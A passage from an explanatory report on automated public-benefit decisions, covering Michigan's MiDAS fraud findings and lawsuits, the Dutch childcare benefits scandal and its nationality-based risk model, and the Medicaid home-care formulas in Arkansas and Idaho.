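| How the agency reached the finding | MiDAS decided the case from the information available | MiDAS started the case and referred it to an investigator |
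| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

Altogether, the state reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70%, and promised $20.8 million in refunds. It had dropped criminal charges against 186 people the month before, WXYZ reported.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so MiDAS had often identified a real overpayment and misclassified it as fraud.

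The lower reversal rate for partly automated cases suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't show how much, because the cases MiDAS referred to them may have differed from the start. Staff also didn't necessarily look into intent, since they could decide a case with the same logic trees, which led to a fraud finding whenever the claimant had not replied.

Partway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency listed the reasons for 6,872 reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, it had reached the claimant and learned something new. The agency often could not get weekly wages from employers, and without them it reversed the averaged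 cases. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove.

Much of the coverage of MiDAS gives a higher error rate, 93%. That figure comes from an early stage of the review, in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Associated Press (2017). The final rate of 85% covers nearly twice as many fully automated cases. In 2019 a federal appeals court attributed the 93% figure to Michigan's Auditor General, but the claimants' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced such an audit.

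The Michigan Office of the Auditor General's audit of the software, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), found that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 and that judges sided with the agency in 21% of the cases that did not involve fraud, FOX 17 (2016) reported. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the agency won only 8% of fraud appeals and treats the remaining 92% as the system's error rate. But that figure covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who did not. FOX 17 (2016) also reported that a second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them of fraud.

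### The lawsuits

The state settled the first federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. The settlement did not resolve whether people could claim compensation for what the state had done to them.

Grant Bauserman brought that question to the state courts. He had collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed online within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before properly considering his evidence. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to every payment and had concealed nothing, and it later returned his money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) also describes what happened to Teddy Broe, who joined the case. The agency had sent its messages to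 an online account that Broe had stopped using after his benefits ended. It took his tax refunds too, then reversed its decision and repaid him.

Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015, on behalf of himself and others in the same position, arguing that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to respond. The parties first argued over whether the claims were too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline for suing ran from the day the state took a person's property, not from the day it issued the fraud finding, so Bauserman and Broe had filed in time.

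In July 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third objected to replacing an older test, which weighed several factors, and would have denied compensation in this case under that test. The state then settled for $20 million. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the agreement in late January 2024 and that it covers about 3,000 people.

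Cahoo and the other four claimants had less success in federal court, where they sued agency officials and the contractors. The court refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the questionnaires deficient and allowed claims against Moffett-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG to continue. The court repeated an appeal judge's remark that "MiDAS did not create itself" when it rejected FAST's defence that the company had only followed the agency's instructions.

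In 2023 the federal appeals court dismissed the claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey. Its opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), explains that officials are immune from such claims unless they violated clearly established law. The four claimants still in the case had lost money months or years after the fraud findings, and the agency had sent them notices and offered them appeals in the meantime. No earlier case clearly made that procedure unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, and the claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

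### What the state changed

Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) added requirements for notice and examination, and state law now prohibits a fraud finding based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), the agency also worked with Civilla, a Detroit non-profit, to rewrite its letters to the public.

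The agency kept MiDAS, which it still described in December 2023 as antiquated and awaiting replacement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues*, 2023). Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that auditors later found an error in the opposite direction. The agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and set penalties too low in 49.4% of cases, so it may have missed $840 million in penalties.

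## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a small error, a total repayment

For about ten years, until December 2019, the Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year of childcare benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of a childcare bill. Many parents were also accused of fraud, as in Michigan, where software had labeled honest mistakes as fraud. But Dutch parents who had acted in good faith could owe just as much. The authority set the debt without considering the size of the error or the family's ability to pay.

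The tax authority used an algorithm that learned from past cases and discriminated against people without Dutch nationality. But even Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the algorithm, treats it as a small but important part of the scandal. The enormous debts came from how officials and judges interpreted a statute. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents and refused others an affordable repayment plan, neither of which depended on the algorithm.

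### An advance that parents might have to return

The Netherlands introduced the childcare benefit in 2005. Parents choose a registered childcare centre or childminder, and the state covers part of the cost. In 2021 its share ranged from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for those with low incomes. Parents pay the rest, called the personal contribution, and must be able to prove with bank statements that they paid it. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, explains that the state's payment is legally a provisional advance.

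Parents estimate the coming year's childcare costs when they apply, and the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration pays them based on that estimate. After the year ends, the department works out what they were entitled to and reclaims any excess. Because its computer system was inadequate until 2011, the department sometimes made this check five years after awarding the benefit, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

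Noor, an invented parent, has childcare costs of €10,000 a year. The state covers 90%, so she receives €9,000 in advance and has to pay €1,000 herself. At the settlement she can document only €600 of her €1,000. That leaves €9,600 in proven costs, and a proportional correction would be:

entitlement = 0.9 × €9,600 = €8,640

repayment = €9,000 − €8,640 = €360

Under the all-or-nothing approach, the department set her entitlement at zero:

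repayment = €9,000 − €0 = €9,000

This is 25 times the proportional correction, and Noor has already spent the money on childcare. If her records have a similar gap three years in a row, she owes €27,000. Some real families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years of it.

Full repayment was hardest on people with low incomes because they received the largest benefits. If a family's childcare bill was €10,000, a missing signature would cost them €9,600 if they were reimbursed at the 96% rate, and about €3,330 at the lowest rate.

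### A strict reading and no hardship clause

Under Article 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, if a settlement produced an amount to recover, the parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The department read this as a duty to reclaim the whole benefit. But the article applies only after someone has calculated the amount to recover. If Noor was entitled to €8,640 of the €9,000 she received, she owes the entire €360 difference. She owes all €9,000 only if the department first decides she was entitled to nothing.

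In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the benefit at zero when a parent had not paid the personal contribution. He advised that it could set a reduced benefit instead and should assess each case individually, but he also called setting it at zero "arguable". The department chose zero because it believed it was dealing with fraud, and later applied the same rule to parents who had only made administrative errors.

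An official who thought a debt was absurd had no hardship clause to use. In 2004 the Advisory Division of the Council of State, which reviews draft laws, recommended one for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department handled so many payments that it had to process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this. The Council for the Judiciary had warned that a hardship clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament passed only a narrow clause that dealt with the effects of the assets test and did not help a parent with incomplete bank records. A broader clause followed in July 2020.

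A hardship clause could have let an official waive Noor's €9,000 debt as unreasonable, but a proportional calculation would have been better because it would never have produced that debt. The Venice Commission also cautioned that very general hardship clauses can leave judges to make policy, and recommended tailoring each clause to the law it belongs to.

Ministers had several chances to change the practice. In 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, wanted parents who had used a childcare provider called De Appelbloesem to pay only their missing contributions. After a court ruling that December, his officials told him that the law now required full recovery. In late 2014 the tax authority itself proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which would have cost Noor €400. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which was responsible for childcare policy,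 opposed the change. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported it, but neither he nor the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, drew up a proposal.

### Why the highest court agreed, and why it changed course

Some parents won in the lower courts. The tax authority then appealed to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, which upheld the all-or-nothing approach. Another division of the Council had recommended the hardship clause.

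Article 3:4 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to weigh the interests that its decision directly affects. The harm to a person may not be disproportionate to the purpose of the decision. But the duty to weigh interests applies only where no other statute limits it. The Council of State took the view that childcare law gave officials no discretion over the reclaim, and that Article 3:4 therefore could not apply, whatever share of the benefit was at stake.

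The court also rejected an argument based on the European Convention on Human Rights' protection of possessions. It held that an advance was not a possession because parents could not reasonably believe they were entitled to the money before the authority had checked their claim. The Venice Commission pointed out that the check often came years later and that families had needed the payments in the meantime. It also noted that the same court had weighed proportionality in other disputes about means-tested benefits.

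The court's rulings and the department's practice reinforced each other. The department had sought court approval for its strict approach. Once the court approved it, officials could tell ministers that a milder approach would require a change in the law.

On 23 October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position in two judgments, although Parliament had not changed the statute. The court explained that it had come to see how serious and extensive the financial consequences were through the many similar cases it had received over the years. It now held that when a parent has paid part of the costs, the authority can base the benefit on that part. It also held that the authority has discretion over the amount it reclaims, so it must weigh the parent's interests under Article 3:4. Noor's debt could then be set at €360, and an official could consider whether to reclaim even that.

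Two weeks before the judgments, the state secretaries for finance and social affairs had decided to work out a proportional rule. The government introduced it on 25 December 2019. In the Venice Commission's view, the court's reversal confirmed that the strict reading had never been the only possible one.

### What the risk classification model did

The all-or-nothing rule determined how much an error cost, and a separate risk classification model helped determine whose application an official would check. The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

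The department started using the model in 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect past applications, and retrained it as new examples were added. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare location. Training produced a scorecard that gave each indicator a value. Every month the model used the scorecard to give each new application or change a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored.

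Officials then checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. If they usually checked 100 a month, the model selected about 1,200 applications a year, while about 583,000 households received the benefit. That would be about 8,400 applications in seven years, far fewer than the number of people the department accused of intent or gross negligence.

The model estimated only whether an application was wrong. As in Michigan, an error alone could not show that the parent had lied.

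The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the official who received a flagged case could not see which indicators had raised its score. If a long journey to the childcare centre had contributed, for example, the official could not simply ask the parent about it. The official reviewed the application and often asked for supporting documents. Amnesty found that parents also struggled to learn what was wrong, because the tax authority consistently refused to explain what information it considered false or what evidence was missing.

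A high score could delay a payment and require the parent to send evidence. If the official approved the application, the department paid the delayed amount. The department's director said the score was meant to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later. A high score exposed a parent to closer scrutiny by a department that could reclaim a full year's benefit over one error, although the score alone did not create a debt.

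### How nationality entered the model

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it received a higher score, although this alone was not enough to make the score high. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The department then dropped it because it no longer helped predict errors.

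Nationality has some legal relevance, because people who are not Dutch must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit. But the indicator was a poor proxy for lawful residence. It treated a German parent registered with a Dutch municipality, and therefore lawfully resident, the same as someone with no right to stay. The data protection authority suggested a better indicator that combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit. It concluded that the existing indicator discriminated by nationality without an objective justification.

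The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination, but Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling. It argues that nationality can be part of ethnicity, and that choosing the indicator reflected a belief that some nationalities are more prone to fraud. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, however, so it is weaker evidence of such a belief than officials' own actions. Amnesty reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and selected them by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean generally have Dutch nationality, so the indicator would not have raised their scores.

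The tax authority made these practices harder to uncover. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the Benefits department acknowledged that the tax authority's statements had been incorrect or incomplete. The data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reported that the data protection authority later fined the minister of finance €2.75 million over the processing of nationality data.

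### Stopping payments to whole groups

In 2013 Dutch media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The government had already taken a harder line on fraud, and the case added to the pressure. That summer the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to find people who organised large-scale fraud. Its childcare investigations were mostly of providers and the agencies that placed children with childminders.

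When the department suspected a provider or agency, it stopped the benefits of all the parents who used it, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. It then demanded evidence from the parents and examined it with suspicion. Senior officials knew that some of these parents could be innocent. Officials assumed internally that 80% of a group were in the wrong and 20% were not, but they had no figures to support this. Even on that assumption, stopping payments to 300 families would penalize 60 that had done nothing wrong.

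In a case known as CAF 11, investigators consulted prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childminding agency. The department still treated the agency's customers as potential fraudsters. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. The department's technical coordinator had recommended compensation in a memo five months earlier, but managers decided against it.

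The harm from the mass stoppages came from officials' decisions, since the risk classification model did not choose these groups. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority started from tips, for example from the police or municipal health services, and occasionally looked up the model's scores for more information.

Separately from the model, officials in these investigations also searched the database by nationality and recorded which nationalities were present in a suspected group. In one case, according to Amnesty, suspicion of 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority's own preliminary report on the case found no connection between nationality and misuse of the benefit.

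The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set up a similar project in late 2013 to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business. It planned to stop the benefits of parents whose records contained errors, which would cut off the agencies' income. Officials called these parents "parents committing fraud". But according to the project proposal, most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets, so an agency's poor record-keeping could put parents at risk. Asscher approved the project and later testified that he had not realised it would work mainly through parents' finances.

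The department also had a financial reason to find errors. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly.

### The label that blocked affordable repayment

A parent who could not repay a debt could ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly instalments based on what the family could afford. After two years the parent could stop paying, but the tax authority could deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

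The tax authority refused a personal payment plan if it thought the debt probably resulted from intent or gross negligence. Parents labelled this way had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. On a debt of €9,000, Noor would have to pay €375 a month. If she could afford only €50 a month, a personal plan would have required €1,200 over the two years. Parents who missed instalments risked losing their cars or homes, and the label could also prevent parents from getting debt counselling.

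According to the 2020 report of the House of Representatives of the States General, the tax authority applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. In a random sample, 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had not given them to the parent, so it does not show that 94% of the people were innocent. Even so, the authority had imposed a severe penalty without establishing or explaining the grounds. A common reason for applying the label was that the parent had reported the end of childcare late.

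In February 2016 an official memo proposed automatically labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 as grossly negligent, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. Amnesty says this was done in practice, but the parliamentary committee could not establish what had become of the proposal. Such a threshold would have made the all-or-nothing rule even harsher. Noor would have owed €360 under a proportional rule, far below the threshold, but with a debt of €9,000 she would have been labelled grossly negligent because of an amount that the department's own calculation had produced.

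Families spent years living on a minimum income. Amnesty links the reclaims and fraud accusations to evictions, unemployment, mental illness and divorce.

### How the inquiries divided the blame

The 2020 committee concluded that Parliament, the administration and the courts had breached basic principles of the rule of law. Parliament had passed inflexible legislation, officials had acted against groups without considering individuals, and judges had failed to protect those individuals. The committee examined the group investigations, the "intent or gross negligence" label and the all-or-nothing rule, but its remit excluded the use of nationality in risk profiles.

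It also found that information about the harm often did not reach ministers. Weekers and Wiebes blamed this on a "layer of loam" in the bureaucracy. But some warnings did reach them. Asscher received letters from affected parents in 2013 and 2014, and Wiebes heard in late 2014 that full repayment could cause serious financial problems. In September 2017, less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes told Parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

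The Venice Commission suggested that the law's lack of discretion could be seen as the root cause, but added that the tax authority had made matters worse by choosing the all-or-nothing approach. Either a better statute or a different decision by the department in 2009 could have prevented much of the harm. The Commission still regarded the Netherlands as a well-functioning state whose safeguards had eventually worked, though far too slowly.

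In *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a House of Representatives committee of inquiry into fraud policy across social security and benefits found that all three branches of government had been "blind" to people. It found that lawmakers had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and it warned that the patterns behind the scandal persisted. The committee recommended abolishing the benefits system, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, and moving the court that had upheld the all-or-nothing rule out of the Council of State. It also wanted enforcement to take account of individual circumstances in every case.

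Better risk scoring would not address most of these criticisms. A model that did not use nationality and flagged only real errors would still have sent Noor's case to an official, who would have calculated the same €9,000 debt. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer fraud model, but the selection of cases was only one source of harm in the childcare scandal.

### Compensation, and what a flat payment leaves out

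The government compensated the CAF 11 parents first and had paid 280 of the 287 by 24 December 2019. A year later, it announced at least €30,000 for every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more for those with higher financial losses. The cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021.

A flat payment spares families from proving every loss before they receive anything, but it doesn't reflect how much harm each suffered. Noor might have repaid €9,000 without losing her home or job, while another parent might have lost both, yet each would initially receive €30,000. The second parent would have to seek the rest through an individual assessment, and in 2021 some families faced a wait of years for compensation. Amnesty also objected that the payment offered no specific redress for discrimination. A parent the model had selected partly because of nationality would receive the same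 amount as one it had not.

The scheme eventually compensated about 44,000 people, although the government had expected several thousand. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC based this on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos.

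The disputed payments went to parents who qualified because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter first. Without a letter, they would have had no chance to show they were not committing fraud, which the government treated as evidence of bias. But the tax authority kept a register of these letters, and officials warned from the start that it listed many of the parents. Successive state secretaries barred the staff handling compensation from using it. Earlier in 2026, government auditors concluded that there was no doubt about the register's accuracy.

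The register was relevant and on file, but it could not affect the decision. Evidence had failed to help parents in much the same way years before, though this time the omission favoured the claimant. The ministry explained that officials had widely assumed the register was incomplete, so the government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Because the tax authority had treated parents as suspects for years, there was a case for accepting some mistaken payments to avoid rejecting real victims. That case weakened once there was good evidence that the register was reliable.

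The figure of 20,000 remains uncertain. A letter shows that a parent had a chance to respond, but not that the later reclaim was proportionate, so some of these parents may have suffered in other ways. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It said it would have to reassess every file to determine how many parents it had wrongly compensated.

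## Medicaid home care in Arkansas and Idaho: formulas that cut support

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, funded jointly by the federal government and the states. It can pay carers to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating, so that they don't have to move into an institution.

*Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil), which compares five states' formulas, explains that each state designs its own rules for who gets Medicaid home care and how much. Lecher (2018) reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that states have looked for new ways to contain costs and distribute the help they can afford as more people have come to need care. Arkansas and Idaho both used needs assessment tools. The Australian, Michigan and Dutch agencies had demanded money from people, but in Arkansas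 and Idaho people lost some of the help they relied on to get out of bed, wash or eat.

### From a nurse's decision to 23 groups

Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each person, asked roughly 30 questions and set their weekly hours of care. The department then introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still set the hours. This account comes from *ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the free legal service that sued the department.

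In January 2016 the department merged its programmes for older people and for younger disabled adults into one, called ARChoices, and took away the nurses' discretion. Nurses still asked the questions, but software used the answers to place each person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), and everyone in a group received the same number of hours.

The old programmes had allowed up to 48 hours a week for older people and 56 for younger ones. Under the new system, most people were limited to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). People who met special criteria, such as needing a ventilator or a feeding tube, could get more. The official maximum was 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it.

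Many of the answers that counted were scores for how much help a person needed, from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. Legal Aid's guide lists moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, using it, and eating. The eating score covered getting food into the mouth but not preparing the meal. Certain diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and problems such as pressure sores, fever or weight loss also affected the result. A single point could greatly change the result, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

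These scores measure how much help a person needs with a task but not how long the task takes. Suppose two people both score 5, "maximal assistance", for using the toilet. One needs 10 minutes of help each time, while the other has muscle spasms and needs 30. If each goes six times a day, the first needs 7 hours of toilet help a week and the second needs 21. If their other answers match, the software puts them in the same group and gives them the same hours. A nurse with discretion could have allowed for the 14-hour difference.

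In a separate decision, the department itself set the number of hours for each group. It admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based those numbers on. This made it hard for anyone to check whether a group's hours were enough for the people in it.

### Bradley Ledgerwood's lost hours

Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and has served as an alderman in the town of Cash. He needs help to eat, dress and change position, and his parents, Ann and David, provide it. Based on a nurse's assessment, the state used to pay for 56 hours of their care a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020).

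Ledgerwood and his mother told the blogger Hope K, in *The People vs Artificial Intelligence*, that the state cut his care from 56 hours a week to 32 in early 2016. The 43% cut left him an average of about four and a half hours a day instead of eight. When Ledgerwood asked the nurses why, they told him that a computer was calculating his hours. His mother thought it must be a mistake.

Ann Ledgerwood had given up a well-paid job to look after her son. She cooks for him, bathes him, takes him to the toilet and pulls up his covers when he gets cold. He still needed all of this care after the cut, so his parents could either do some of it unpaid or leave it undone.

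People without a relative at home had fewer ways to make up lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. Lecher reports that the state cut her care to 32 hours even though her condition had not changed. Other people described going without food, staying in soiled clothes, missing treatments and facing a greater risk of falls, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage (2017).

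### Who lost hours, and how many

In May 2016 the department found that the new system had cut hours for 47% of people in the programme, or about 4,000 people. It provided no data on the size of the cuts or how much other people had gained.

The available figures on the size of the cuts come from people who sought legal help. About 100 had contacted Legal Aid by 2017. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week, and the state had cut their care by 20% to 60%. Seven people who sued in 2017 alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

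These people are not a random sample, because someone who loses half of their care is more likely to call a lawyer than someone who loses two hours. The average cut across the programme may have been much smaller. But Legal Aid's conclusion that the most severely disabled people lost the most is plausible, because a person with 56 hours would lose more than 16 of them if placed in a group that received fewer than 40, while a person with 20 hours could keep them all.

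State officials said that creating ARChoices had let them clear a waiting list of 554 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in September 2018. With a limited budget, cutting one person's hours can pay for another person's care, and one legislator wanted to know whether the formula had been "unfairly punishing" some people to make room for others. The department merged the programmes and introduced the formula at the same time, so the shorter waiting list does not show that the cuts paid for the new places.

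Cuts could also cost the state money. The department estimated that it spent an average of about $18,000 on a person in ARChoices and $50,000 on a person in an institution. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, knew of two people who had entered institutions because their care was reduced.

### Errors that officials could not see

Craig Cloud, who ran the division responsible for the programme, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. The nurses did not know how it worked either. The algorithm was 16 pages long, and an outside company had turned it into software.

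Lawyers found faults that the department had missed. The company had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). During a federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the RUG system produced different results for the same person.

The company could fix the cerebral palsy error by correcting the code, but that would not necessarily have given Ledgerwood back his 56 hours. In November 2016, only 158 people in the programme were in the group that received 46 hours, and most of the others were limited to fewer than 40.

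Appeals rarely helped people whose group was assigned too few hours for their needs. According to figures cited by a state legislator, 281 people appealed over two years and nine succeeded. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer at the advocacy organisation Disability Rights Arkansas, told legislators that people could win only by showing that the department had not given them proper notice of the cut or that the nurse had recorded an answer incorrectly. He said doctors and nurses had testified that people were "likely going to die" without more hours, and that those people still lost.

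If Nichols was correct, the 3% success rate mainly shows how little a hearing could examine, rather than how accurate the formula was. Hearings received medical evidence about a person's needs, but nobody there had the power to override the formula and change the hours.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old from West Helena, sued in federal court in May 2016. In July, Judge D. P. Marshall dismissed Ledgerwood's claim because his circumstances at the time did not give him standing, or the right to sue. Marshall ordered the state not to cut Jacobs's hours before the trial but refused to stop it from using the assessment tool, according to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

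Jacobs won part of her case that November. Marshall ruled that the department had not given adequate notice of the change in how it set people's hours. Marshall ruled for the department on her other main argument, that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, according to the judgment reproduced by Justia. In *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), Legal Aid of Arkansas welcomed the ruling as a relief for more than 7,000 people, but it later acknowledged that the ruling had fixed only some of the problems.

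Legal Aid sued in state court in January 2017 on behalf of Ledgerwood and six others. Arkansas law requires an agency to tell the public about a new rule before adopting it, and the department's public notice had not mentioned the RUGs. Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven people's hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld his order that November. On 14 May 2018, Griffen ruled that the department had never properly adopted the formula and barred it from using the formula until it did.

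Marshall based his ruling on the notice the department had given the people affected, and Griffen based his on the notice it had given the public. The department could therefore keep the same groups and hours if it followed the right procedure.

It tried to do so within days by adopting an emergency rule, which state law allows without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The state's highest court overturned the contempt finding 5–2 in April 2019, ruling that the department had followed a lawful procedure, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

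### The dispute over nurses' discretion

While the ban was in force, the department said it had no way to enrol new people or reassess current recipients. Legal Aid replied that nurses could simply go back to setting the hours. The state consulted the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

George Failla, a senior official there, replied by email in June 2018 that Arkansas had to use the method described in its federal waiver, which allowed it to run the programme. Failla added that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Mark White, a deputy director at the department, said the email confirmed that the state needed a federally approved assessment tool.

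The argument for consistency has some merit, since under a formula nobody loses hours because a nurse is strict or tired. But this formula gave the same hours to people who needed different amounts of help.

De Liban argued that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that Failla might not have known all the facts. Until 2016 Arkansas had used an electronic assessment but let nurses decide the hours, which shows that a state can standardise the questions without standardising the result. But the state could not safely ignore the email, because the federal government paid about 70% of the programme's costs and could withhold the money if the state broke the terms of its waiver.

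The ban hurt people too. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for the department to award them hours, and another 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. White said some of those waiting had ended up in institutions. The department held public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and on 8 October Griffen allowed it to use the formula again. The Arkansas Supreme Court later dismissed the state's appeal against the original ban as moot because of the new rule, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

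### Minutes per task, with a spending limit

Arkansas replaced the RUGs in January 2019. The new method estimates how many minutes of help a person needs with each task, such as dressing, eating or bathing, and adds them up. It can distinguish between a person who needs 10 minutes of help using the toilet and one who needs 30.

The new rules also capped the state's yearly spending on each person, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported before they took effect. The cap was $30,000 for people who needed total or extensive help with moving, eating and using the toilet, $20,000 for those who needed help with only two of these, and $5,000 for people with less extensive needs. At an illustrative rate of $18 an hour, $30,000 pays for about 32 hours of care a week. Someone whose tasks add up to 50 hours would still get 32, even though the formula would now measure the other 18.

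People already receiving more than $30,000 of care could keep all of it in 2019 and 95% of it in 2020. The limits were part of a plan to slow the growth of Medicaid spending. Consultants working for a nursing home association had helped draft the rules months before the public saw them, although the department said it had made all the policy decisions itself.

The state also changed how it decided who could stay in the programme. A nurse from the contractor Optum now asked the questions, and an algorithm used the answers to sort people into tiers that determined their eligibility, according to the court document in CounselStack's *Elder v. Putnam*. By April 2019, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people who had lost their places because the tool rated their needs as too extensive or not extensive enough.

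According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a web page by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, the new system found 30% of people ineligible, and many of them lost their care before they could appeal. The figure comes from one side of the dispute. Losing eligibility is more serious than a cut in hours because it ends the person's care under the programme.

In January 2026 the Arkansas department proposed that doctors, instead of a contractor, should decide who qualifies for a related service, personal care at home. State senator Missy Irvin objected that doctors depend on keeping their patients and that a patient refused by one doctor would go to another. The department withdrew the proposal to rework it, according to KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal*.

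### How Idaho calculated a budget

Idaho sets an annual budget for each adult in its home care programme for people with developmental disabilities. In 2012 a group of these adults sued over cuts to their budgets in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case that grew to represent about 3,600 people. K.W. was a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Assessors had given him a functional age of 15 months, and his doctors had determined that he needed monitoring and help around the clock, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*.

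The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor visited the person, together with a relative or guardian, and filled in a form of about six pages. Software then turned the answers into money. It started from a fixed amount, called the constant, and added or subtracted a sum for each answer. For a woman known as K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 included these steps:

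constant: $24,476.75

after the adjustment for her age: $24,476.75 − $3,190.68 = $21,286.07

after the adjustment for her living situation: $21,286.07 + $8,881.87 = $30,167.94

Her other answers then raised or lowered the total. The services she chose had to fit within the final figure.

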